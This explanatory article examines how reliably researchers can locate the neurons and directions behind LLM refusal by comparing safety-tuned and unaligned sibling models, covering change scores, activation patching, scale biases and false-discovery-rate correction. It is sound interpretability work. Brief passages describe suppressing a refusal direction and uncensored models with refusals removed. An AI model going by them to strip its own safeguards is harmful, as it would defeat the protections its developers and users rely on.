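# Statistical reliability of locating safety components by comparing safety-tuned and unaligned models

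## What is compared, and what a localization claim says

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. Developers train them to do this, and researchers want to know which parts of the network produce the refusals. A common method is to take two models that share most of their history, one that refuses harmful requests and one that mostly does not, run both on the same text, and rank the parts by how much their activity differs between the two models. The question is whether the parts that differ most are the ones that produce refusal.

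A study makes a *localization claim* when it names a set of components and attributes a behavior to them. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared a model before and after safety training and described neurons "responsible for safety behaviors". Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, point out that if a safety region exists, a developer could keep the refusals intact by freezing it while others adapt the model to new tasks. But inferring that the components that differ most also produce the behavior is a hard statistical problem, because there are many components and few models, and the compared models differ in many ways besides refusal. Geneticists faced a similar problem when they compared thousands of genes between small groups of patients.

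### Training stages

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. For example, Olmo 3, a family of models with public data and public intermediate versions, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This was followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted toward code, math and question answering, then another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The Olmo team deliberately put some instruction data into midtraining, so a base model may already have seen examples of an assistant at work.

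Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then trains it on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to people's judgments and trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from the pairs, without a reward model. Olmo 3 adds a round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model can learn to refuse at more than one of these stages, from example refusals in the SFT data or from pairs in which the better answer is a refusal.

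### The parts that researchers score

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for the token at position *i* in layer *l* as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

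The attention block (Attn) consists of several attention heads and brings in information from earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both contain weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes with those weights when it processes a particular text. A direction is a pattern across the whole residual stream that can be more or less strongly present at a given token.

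Studies differ in which component they use for a localization claim. Li and colleagues examined four methods, which search for safety in individual weights, in neurons, in a run of consecutive layers, and in the weights of a LoRA adapter (a small set of add-on matrices trained in place of the full network). Definitions of "neuron" also differ. In one of those four methods it is a row or column of a weight matrix, including matrices in the attention block, while Chen and colleagues mean one activation in the middle of an MLP. The shares of "safety neurons" reported in two papers may therefore refer to different objects.

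### Refusal as a measured outcome

Measured refusal also depends on the method used to detect it. The simplest method is string matching, in which a script counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used this as their refusal score and added a safety score, for which a second model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answer as harmful or harmless. They used both because a stock phrase does not show whether the rest of the answer is coherent or harmless.

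String matching and judge models can give very different refusal rates for the same answers. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) applied both methods to answers to unsafe prompts from two models, LLaDA and Dream, running under a safety intervention. Matching the opening words classified 53.5% of LLaDA's answers as refusals, while the judge model WildGuard classified 97.5% as refusals. For Dream, the figures were 69.5% and 91.5%. A researcher who uses string matching to compare a safety-tuned and an unaligned model may therefore be measuring a difference in phrasing, and the components that differ most may be those that produce apologetic wording.

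A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers without refusing. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested base models on harmful requests, some written in a letter-substitution cipher or without vowels. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the requests. The rest of its answers probably include some that didn't address the request, as base models' answers often don't.

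### Kinds of sibling pair

**Base and chat.** Developers of open models often publish both versions, which makes this the easiest pair to obtain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found refusal phrases in 21% of the base Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmful prompts and in 98% of the chat version's. The two versions also differ in nearly everything else that makes a model an assistant, including the conversational format, the tone and the habit of following instructions at all. The label "instruct" does not guarantee refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measured a compliance rate of about 0.7 on harmful requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Because the developers of such models do not disclose their alignment data, the paper's main analysis uses base models tuned for the study.

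**Fine-tuned and preference-tuned.** Both siblings already follow instructions, so the gap between them is narrower. Chen and colleagues used a pair of this kind. Outside researchers can now assemble chains of such pairs from public checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists checkpoints after each post-training stage for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, including two OLMo 3 lines that branch from the same base, one for explicit reasoning and one for conversation. A single stage can still change several behaviors at once. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the preference stage in OLMo 3's conversational line also pushes the model toward shorter answers, so a neuron whose activity shifts at that stage may be related to brevity.

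The tuning method matters as well as the stage. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models in three ways: plain SFT, SFT with written-out reasoning about whether a request is safe, and a preference method called ORPO. They extracted a refusal direction from each model. Each method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods, with the reasoning variant differing most, and the resulting models also behaved differently.

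| Llama-3.1-8B version | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT prompts | Refusals of safe prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, which is true for the two SFT variants. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it instead of using the 20,000 that the others used. Some of ORPO's distance from the rest may therefore come from the data. Even so, different recipes clearly produce different safety-tuned models, and a component that changes under one recipe may not change under another.

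**Safety-tuned and helpful-only.** This pair comes closest to isolating safety, though smaller differences remain. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the original form, in which one model learned only from judgments of which answer was more helpful and the other also learned from judgments of harmlessness. The harmlessness data came from crowdworkers who were trying to provoke bad answers, so the second model saw additional data with an unusual range of topics and tones. Anthropic still makes such pairs. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) defines helpful-only snapshots as models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed".

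OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) shows how closely a developer can match the models it compares. Its two models are both safety-tuned, with different strategies, but share the same architecture, pretraining text and remaining post-training recipe. The paper also compares two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, data and general ability. Researchers outside the companies mostly have to use loosely matched pairs like this second one, or train their own models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses models trained for the study, on the grounds that differences inside standard chat models may reflect their training history rather than how refusal works.

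**Safety-tuned and uncensored.** In this pair, the unaligned model is made from a finished safety-tuned model by removing its refusals, either through further training or by editing the weights. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original repositories of such models and 8,164 redistributions. It also cites an earlier survey in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so many of them still refuse a fair amount. Comparing the two models shows what the removal changed, which may differ from what safety training changed. The removal can also disturb unrelated behavior. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that refusal-removed models made more optimistic stock-market calls than their originals.

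### Comparing models and comparing prompts

A separate line of work looks for refusal inside a single model. The weights stay the same and the prompts vary, whereas a sibling comparison keeps the prompts and varies the weights. The best-known example is the difference-in-means method of Arditi and colleagues. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual stream over each set, at every layer *l* and at each position *i* after the instruction:

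$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

Each *r* is a candidate direction. They tried the candidates on further prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal while disturbing the model least. In all 13 chat models they studied, suppressing the chosen direction made the model refuse harmful requests much less often, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

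This design uses only one model, so it avoids the problem of mismatched siblings. Its own confound is that harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic, vocabulary and mood as well as in whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues concede that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". The method also cannot show whether safety training created the direction or whether it already existed.

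Du and colleagues combined the two designs by computing a direction within each model and then comparing the directions across sibling models. The base model's refusal direction had little similarity to the chat model's. Suppressing the chat model's direction cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while suppressing the base model's direction in the chat model left the rate at 95%. By contrast, a direction for true versus false statements changed little through training.

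### Three claims in one

The sentence "these neurons produce refusal" usually bundles three claims, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One is about change: the component behaves differently in the two siblings. A sibling comparison measures this directly, and strictly speaking measures nothing else.

Another claim is that altering the component changes refusal. Testing this requires an experiment on the running model, and a component can pass or fail whatever its rank in the comparison. A model presumably has to recognize what a request is about before it can refuse it, and that ability may predate safety training. Du and colleagues found that the places where Llama-3.1-8B stores facts hardly moved between the base and chat versions, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven of their datasets. If knowledge of dangerous subjects is as stable as knowledge of cities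 and translations, some components that refusal requires will rank near the bottom of a list sorted by change.

"Effect" can mean either that a component is enough to cause a behavior or that the behavior depends on it. In a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 100% by adding that model's refusal direction. Suppressing the same direction lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 99% to 79%. In this model, the direction was enough to cause refusal, but the model still refused most harmful prompts without it.

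The remaining claim is specificity, which means that the component serves safety and little else. Damaging a part that the model needs to understand English would change its refusals, but also everything else it does. Li and colleagues require something similar of any "safety region" and call it locality. They also require reliability, which corresponds to effect, and they require that different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same region. In their reading of the literature, most studies had checked reliability and locality to some extent, but none had verified that different datasets lead to the same region.

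### Null hypothesis, standard error, p-value

For any of these claims, a researcher has to ask what the data would look like if the claim were false. The null hypothesis is a precise statement that there is no effect of interest. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on 2,000 adversarial prompts, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 35.3% of the time after plain SFT and 36.6% after SFT with reasoning. The null hypothesis here is that the two versions have the same underlying rate and that the 1.3-point gap comes from the particular prompts in the test.

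The standard error is the typical size of such accidental variation. For a rate *p* over *n* prompts it is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n},$$

which gives about 1.1 points for each version. For the difference between them it is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.5 points, if one treats the two sets of answers as independent. The observed gap is smaller than one standard error. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a gap at least as large as the one observed, and here it is about 0.39, so the data give no reason to think that the versions differ. Between the base model (51.2%) and the SFT version the gap is 15.9 points, more than ten standard errors, and the p-value is vanishingly small. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often read it that way.

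The same arithmetic works for a component, with its average activation in place of the rate of harmful answers. The usual null hypothesis is then that the average is equal in both models, and rejecting it supports only the claim about change. With enough text, a test will find a significant difference in almost every component, because two models with different training rarely have exactly the same average activation for any neuron, and quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error.

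## Scoring neurons by how much safety training changes them

Researchers usually rank neurons by the size of the difference between the two models, not by its statistical significance. Chen and colleagues built such a ranking in 2024 and tested it by copying the activations of the top neurons from a safety-tuned model into its unaligned counterpart. A revised version of their paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. Both versions report that about 5% of a model's neurons are enough to restore over 90% of its safety performance.

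### Training the two models

Chen and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They first fine-tuned each on about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots from ShareGPT. The resulting SFT model serves as the unaligned model, although it already refuses some requests because ShareGPT contains refusals. They then trained the SFT model with DPO on about 42,500 comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, to produce the safety-tuned DPO model.

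Chen and colleagues used (IA)³ for both steps. This tuning method leaves the network's weights fixed and learns one multiplier for each neuron's activation. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 neurons in its MLP layers, so the multipliers come to about 0.005% of its parameters. Each neuron keeps the same input and output weights, so it plausibly plays the same role in both models, and comparing its activations makes sense. Developers often fine-tune all of a model's weights, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how that would affect their safety neurons.

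### From generated text to a ranking

In the scoring step, called generation-time activation contrasting, the SFT model answers 200 prompts from the harmlessness data, with up to 256 tokens per answer. The SFT and DPO models then each process every prompt followed by the SFT model's answer. Using the same text lets the researchers compare activations token by token, although the DPO model would often have answered differently. They record each neuron's activation at every position from which the SFT model predicted a token of its answer, around 40,000 values per neuron in each model.

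If *N* is the number of these positions and *a* is the activation of neuron *i* at position *t*, the change score is the root mean square of the difference:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\mathrm{SFT}}(t) - a_i^{\mathrm{DPO}}(t)\right)^2}.$$

Squaring stops positive and negative differences from canceling. It also mixes two kinds of change, because the squared score equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the difference. A neuron that is slightly more active everywhere in the DPO model can get the same score as one whose activation is sometimes much higher and sometimes much lower but unchanged on average.

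Chen and colleagues ranked the neurons by this score and called the top 20,000 safety neurons. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B, so the "about 5%" comes from dividing a fixed count by each model's total number of neurons. They chose 20,000 because copying roughly that many activations brought the SFT model close to the DPO model's safety. The lowest score in the selected set was around 0.035 in all three models. Much higher scores were rare, with only 876 neurons in Llama-2-7B exceeding 0.1.

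### Copying activations during generation

To find out whether the top neurons affect behavior, Chen and colleagues used activation patching, in which a program replaces a component's activation with one from another run or model. Patching usually targets a single next-token prediction, but a refusal or a harmful answer takes many tokens. Their dynamic activation patching therefore repeats the replacement for every new token:

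1. The DPO model processes the text so far, and the program stores the activations of the selected neurons.
2. The SFT or base model processes the same text with the stored values in place of its own. Its other neurons work as usual.
3. The program appends the token that the patched model predicts, and the cycle starts again.

The DPO model runs alongside the other model for the whole answer and supplies 20,000 activations at each position. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, most of the selected neurons are in deep layers, where their activations depend on all the changes in earlier layers. A patched neuron may therefore pass on a result that other neurons in the DPO model computed.

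A separate cost model, trained to rate how harmful an answer is, scored the results. Lower scores mean safer answers: a refusal to help steal an ambulance received −19.6, and a list of pranks to play on a senile person received 23.4. The later version of the study expresses the effect of patching as the share of the safety gap that it closes:

$$C = \frac{\text{average score of patched model} - \text{average score of SFT model}}{\text{average score of DPO model} - \text{average score of SFT model}}.$$

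A value of 100% means that the patched model is as safe as the DPO model. Paper Notes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a summary of the later version, lists the SFT models' results on four sets of harmful prompts. It includes a fourth model that was not in the 2024 version.

| SFT model patched | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 101% | 101% | 76% | 73% |
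| Mistral-7B | 90% | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | 96% | 84% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83% | 81% | 68% | 83% |

Only three of the 16 recovery values exceed 90%, and the average is 83%. Recovery for the base version of Llama-2-7B was lower, at 56% to 78%. The 2024 version's claim of over 90% may rest on a ratio of raw scores. On BeaverTails, for example, patching moved Gemma-7B from −8.2 to −12.6, while the DPO model scored −13.6. The patched score is 93% of the DPO score, but patching closed only 81% of the gap between the unpatched and DPO models.

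Closing four-fifths of the gap with a twentieth of the neurons is still a large effect, and it did little damage to general ability. In the 2024 version, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most 0.5 in any model.

The size of the effect depends on the ranking method. The base Llama-2-7B scored 2.2 on BeaverTails without patching and −7.2 with the standard safety neurons. When Chen and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their activations on the prompt, the patched score was −4.2 using all prompt tokens and −1.8 using only the last one. Comparing the DPO model with the base model, rather than with the SFT model, produced a list that worked better for the base model (−10.4) but worse for the SFT model (−10.3, against −12.0 with the standard list).

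### What the p-values test

As a control, Chen and colleagues patched 20,000 random neurons, with the same number from each layer as in the selected set. This had no visible effect on safety. They then used a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, to compare the cost scores after patching the selected neurons with those after patching the random ones. The p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁸.

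The null hypothesis in this test is that patching the selected set and patching a random set lead to equally safe answers on average. Rejecting it shows that the selected set as a whole affects safety more than a random one, but not how many of the 20,000 neurons contribute. If only 2,000 of them produced the entire effect, the p-value could be just as small, and nine out of ten "safety neurons" would be false findings. The ranking doesn't determine how many contribute either, because comparing any two models produces a top 20,000, even if their differences are unrelated to safety.

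Chen and colleagues ran a somewhat finer test by patching successive blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking. The effect shrank quickly, so higher scores go with larger effects. But because each block is so large, the result provides little evidence about any single neuron in it.

To get an error rate for individual neurons, researchers have to test them individually. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) does this in ten vision-language models. A simple classifier first reduces about a million candidate neurons to about a thousand. The researchers then replace each neuron's activation with its average on safe queries, one neuron at a time, and measure how much the probability of refusal drops. They do the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread over the layers in the same proportions, to measure how much patching an arbitrary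 neuron shifts refusal. They count a candidate as confirmed only if its effect differs from the controls' effects by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of tests, and if the classifier and the patching agree on its direction. This procedure does not compare a safety-tuned model with an unaligned one, but the patching test with controls would work equally well on neurons selected by a change score.

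Another result from Chen and colleagues raises doubts about how special the selected neurons are. They trained a classifier to predict whether the model's answer would be harmful, using neuron activations from before the answer starts. The classifier was right 79.4% of the time on average with 1,500 safety neurons and 78.8% with 1,500 random neurons from the same layers. The gap was wider with 150 neurons, at 77.8% against 75.0%. Information that predicts a harmful answer therefore seems to be available in many parts of the network.

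### Why neurons with large activations rank high

The change score is in the same units as the activation, and some neurons normally have much larger activations than others. Combining this score with (IA)³ creates a problem, which is inferred here from the formula because Chen and colleagues did not measure it.

Let *g* be the factor by which DPO changed a neuron's multiplier, so that *g* = 1 means no change and *g* = 1.1 means an increase of 10%. Assume that the recorded activation includes the multiplier, and that the neuron receives roughly the same input in both models. Then its activation in the DPO model is *g* times its activation in the SFT model, and the score becomes

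$$S_i \approx |g_i - 1| \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} a_i^{\mathrm{SFT}}(t)^2}.$$

The second factor is the neuron's usual activation size. A neuron with a usual size of 7 reaches the cutoff of 0.035 if training changes its activation by half a percent. A neuron with a usual size of 0.035 reaches it only if training doubles its activation or reduces it to zero. Both neurons would then get the same score, even though training changed the second one two hundred times as much in relative terms. The list could therefore include a punctuation neuron with large activations that training barely changed, and miss a neuron with small activations that training changed drastically.

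The assumption of equal inputs becomes less accurate in deeper layers, since every earlier layer has changed too. If *h* is the activation before the multiplier *m* is applied, the exact difference is

$$a^{\mathrm{SFT}} - a^{\mathrm{DPO}} = (m^{\mathrm{SFT}} - m^{\mathrm{DPO}})\,h^{\mathrm{SFT}} + m^{\mathrm{DPO}}\,(h^{\mathrm{SFT}} - h^{\mathrm{DPO}}).$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own multiplier and the second from changes earlier in the network. A neuron whose multiplier did not change can still get a high score because of the second term. This term probably tends to be larger in neurons with large activations, because they respond more strongly to a given change in input.

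How much this matters depends on how unequal activation sizes are in practice. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, measured the values that enter the last matrix of each MLP, which are the same values that Chen and colleagues score. In the early and late layers of models such as Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, they found extremely large values, which they call activation spikes. The spikes occur at only a couple of tokens, such as the start marker, a line break or an apostrophe, and mostly at the token's first occurrence. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a related pattern in the residual stream, where a few channels exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude at a few tokens, so researchers who score its directions or channels would face a similar problem.

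The score squares differences before averaging them, so rare large differences count heavily even in an average over 40,000 positions. Suppose a neuron differs between the two models at only one token in each of the 200 answers. Its score is then √(200/40,000), or about 0.07, times the difference at that token, so a difference of 0.5 is enough to reach the cutoff. If the neuron spikes to 100 at that token, a half-percent change in its multiplier would produce such a difference.

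### Signs of a scale effect in the study

The appendices to the 2024 version vary the prompts, the pair of models, the token positions and the block of ranks, but none divides the score by a neuron's activation size. The random control sets match the selected neurons by layer but not by activation size. They also consist mostly of neurons that barely differ between the two models, so copying their activations changes little. The control therefore rules out the possibility that any 20,000 neurons would have the same effect, but not the possibility that the selected neurons just account for most of the overall difference between the models, rather than being special for safety.

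Several of the study's findings would be expected if activation size strongly influenced the ranking. In Gemma-7B, the safety neurons are mainly in the first and last layers, where Yang, Kim and Kim also found the spikes. Chen and colleagues attribute this distribution to Gemma's architecture, which is compatible with an effect of activation size. They also found that the top neurons in Llama-2-7B promote food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety, and they conclude that the mechanism is more complex than avoiding toxic words. A simpler possibility is that some of these neurons handle general grammar and formatting, and rank high because their activations are large. The near-identical rankings across five training seeds also fit this explanation, since a neuron's usual activation size comes mostly from the base model.

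None of this proves that scale drives the ranking. Rankings from safety data correlated much less with rankings from reasoning data than with those from helpfulness data, which is evidence against scale being the whole explanation. To check directly with little compute, a researcher could rank the neurons by their usual activation size alone, without using the DPO model, and count how many of the 20,000 safety neurons are in the top 20,000.

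The raw score is also useful. Each neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so later layers receive the absolute change. When the goal is to find which neurons carry most of the difference between two models, a small relative change in a neuron with large activations may matter more than a big relative change in one with tiny activations. But the raw score is incomplete for this purpose too, because it ignores the length of the output vector. A neuron with a large activation and a short output vector has little influence on later layers.

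Activation size is also a poor guide to which neurons a model needs. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared methods for finding neurons that a model can do without. Attribution methods, which trace a model's output back to the neurons that contributed to it, were two to four orders of magnitude more accurate than selection by activation or by magnitude. None of these methods compares a safety-tuned model with an unaligned one, so the result applies only indirectly to change scores.

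The tuning method may also make safety training look more concentrated than it usually is. Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that DPO shifts activations across all MLP neurons. The neurons that promote toxic words, which earlier explanations had singled out, accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. A few thousand neurons can still carry a large share of such a widespread shift, so this finding doesn't contradict the patching results of Chen and colleagues. But it makes the cutoff at 20,000 harder to interpret as a boundary between neurons that safety training changed and those it didn't.

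### Adjusting the score for variability

The usual remedy for unequal scales is to divide a difference by some measure of how much the quantity normally varies. The choice of measure matters here. An obvious candidate is the t-statistic, which for a single neuron is the average difference between the two models divided by its standard error. But if the neuron's activation in one model is a fixed multiple of its activation in the other, the difference at each position is (1 − *g*) times the activation. Both the average of this difference and its standard deviation contain the factor |1 − *g*|, which cancels:

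$$|t_i| \approx \sqrt{n}\;\frac{|1-g_i|\,|\bar{a}_i|}{|1-g_i|\,s_i} = \sqrt{n}\;\frac{|\bar{a}_i|}{s_i}.$$

Here *n* is the number of independent texts, and *ā* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation across them. A neuron whose multiplier changed by 0.1% gets the same t-statistic as one whose multiplier changed by 50%. The t-statistic measures how reliable a difference is, and under (IA)³ even a tiny difference is very reliable.

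A better divisor is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation across ordinary text within one model, so that the score measures the change in units of the neuron's normal fluctuation. Dividing by the root mean square of the activation instead leaves only |*g* − 1| under the assumptions above. With (IA)³, a researcher can also read the multipliers directly from the tuned model, which would separate the neurons that training changed from those that only received different inputs.

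Neurons that are almost always inactive have a usual activation close to zero, so dividing by it turns a negligible difference into an enormous relative change. A list sorted by relative change may therefore start with neurons that do almost nothing.

Geneticists had a similar difficulty with gene activity. Early studies often compared about three samples per group across thousands of genes. With so few samples, some genes show very little variation by luck, and their t-statistics become huge. The *moderated t-statistic* corrects for this by pulling each gene's variance toward the typical variance of all genes:

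$$\tilde{s}_i^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + d_i s_i^2}{d_0 + d_i},$$

where *s*₀² is the typical variance, *s*ᵢ² is the gene's own variance, and *d*₀ and *d*ᵢ are the weights of the two. The weight *d*ᵢ grows with the number of samples, and the method estimates *d*₀ from the data. Take a gene whose activity differs by 0.1 between two groups of three patients, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 within the groups. The ordinary t-statistic is 6.1, with a p-value of about 0.004. If the typical standard deviation is 0.2 and both weights are 4, the adjusted standard deviation is 0.14, the t-statistic falls to 0.9 and the p-value rises to about 0.41.

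For neurons, this correction helps most when the samples are separately trained models, because a study rarely has more than a few of them. When the samples are thousands of texts, *d*ᵢ is so large that the neuron's own variance dominates the formula, so the divisor for an almost silent neuron stays tiny. Adding a small constant to every divisor, as geneticists have also done, solves that problem more directly.

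Geneticists also plot the size of each gene's change on the horizontal axis against its statistical significance on the vertical axis. They call this a volcano plot because of its shape, and they usually select the genes that pass a threshold on both axes. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, select neurons in a similar way. They compare harmful and harmless prompts within one model and keep the neurons with both a large absolute gap in activation and a strong statistical separation between the two kinds of prompt. An absolute gap still favors large neurons, so a comparison of sibling models would need the relative change on the horizontal axis. A large neuron whose multiplier changed by half a percent would then be high on the plot but close to the center, and a threshold on the size of the change would exclude it.

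## Testing hundreds of thousands of components at once

The vertical axis of a volcano plot needs a threshold too, and a p-value of 0.05 is far too lenient for a whole network. If none of the 352,256 MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B differed between the safety-tuned model and its unaligned counterpart, testing each one at 0.05 would still flag about 17,600 as changed, because a true null hypothesis gives a p-value below 0.05 one time in twenty. If 1,000 neurons did differ and the test detected 800 of them, the other 351,256 would add about 17,560 false positives, or roughly 96% of the reported neurons. This calculation also assumes that "no difference" is a sensible null hypothesis for two trained models, which is doubtful.

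Geneticists have corrected for the number of tests they run for decades. In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) proposed doing the same for directions inside a neural network. They reasoned that screening many random directions is like screening thousands of genes for a disease when almost all of them are expected to be irrelevant.

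### Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and q-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For Llama-2-7B that gives 0.05/352,256, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so a neuron's average activation has to differ between the two models by about 5.3 standard errors instead of 2. This keeps the probability of one or more false findings on the list to at most 5%, which is stricter than most localization studies need. A list of 500 neurons with 20 false ones would still be useful, and Bonferroni may shrink it to 50 to exclude the false ones.

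The false discovery rate (FDR) is a looser standard. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use it for claims about how a model behaves, and the definition is the same for claims about components. If a study reports *R* findings and *V* of them are false, then

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the proportion of false findings averaged over hypothetical repetitions of the study. In a single list produced at an FDR of 0.05, the actual proportion can be zero or as high as 15%.

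The usual way to control the FDR is the procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. If a researcher reports every neuron with a p-value up to *t*, then about *mt* of the *m* tests will be false positives at most. The list has *k* entries, so the false share is about *mt*/*k*, and to keep this below α the cut-off *t* has to stay below *k*α/*m*. The procedure therefore sorts the p-values, compares the *k*-th smallest with *k*α/*m*, finds the last one that passes, and reports it together with all smaller ones. With ten neurons and α = 0.05:

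| Rank *k* | p-value | Threshold *k* × 0.005 | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0475 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.80 |

The fifth p-value is the last to pass, so Benjamini–Hochberg reports five neurons. Without correction there would be six, and Bonferroni, which uses a single threshold of 0.005, reports two. The last passing rank alone determines how many neurons Benjamini–Hochberg reports. If the fourth p-value were 0.022, it would miss its threshold of 0.020, but the fifth would still pass and the procedure would still report all five neurons.

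The adjusted p-value in the right-hand column is the lowest FDR at which a neuron would make the list. It is somewhat pessimistic, because the derivation treats all *m* null hypotheses as true. John Storey's q-value corrects for this by multiplying the adjusted p-value by an estimate of the share of true nulls. The p-values of true nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should lie above 0.5, and doubling the number of p-values found there gives an estimate of how many true nulls there are. In the table only one p-value exceeds 0.5, so the estimated share is 2 in 10. Every adjusted value is then multiplied by 0.2, and eight neurons pass at 0.05, including the one with a p-value of 0.2. Ten tests are far too few for this estimate. It is much more stable with hundreds of thousands of neurons, provided that the p-values of the true nulls are evenly spread.

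### The dispute over 107 memory genes

A dispute in neuroscience shows what can happen when researchers skip the correction, and how the correction can fail when they apply it. In 2024 Wenfei Sun, Stephen Quake, Thomas Südhof and colleagues published *Spatial transcriptomics reveal neuron–astrocyte synergy in long-term memory* in *Nature*. They compared gene activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, between mice that remembered a foot shock and mice in a no-fear condition. They reported 107 genes, across six types of neurons, whose activity differed. According to their figure legend, they counted a gene as different if its unadjusted p-value was below 0.05.

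Eran Mukamel and Zhaoxia Yu objected to the study, first in a preprint, *Gene expression changes in long-term memory unlikely to replicate*, and then in *Nature* itself in June 2025. The Transmitter's *Memory study sparks debate over statistical methods* recounts the exchange. The study had tested 3,350 genes, so about 160 findings would be expected by chance, more than the 107 it reported. When Mukamel and Yu applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, none of the 107 genes remained significant.

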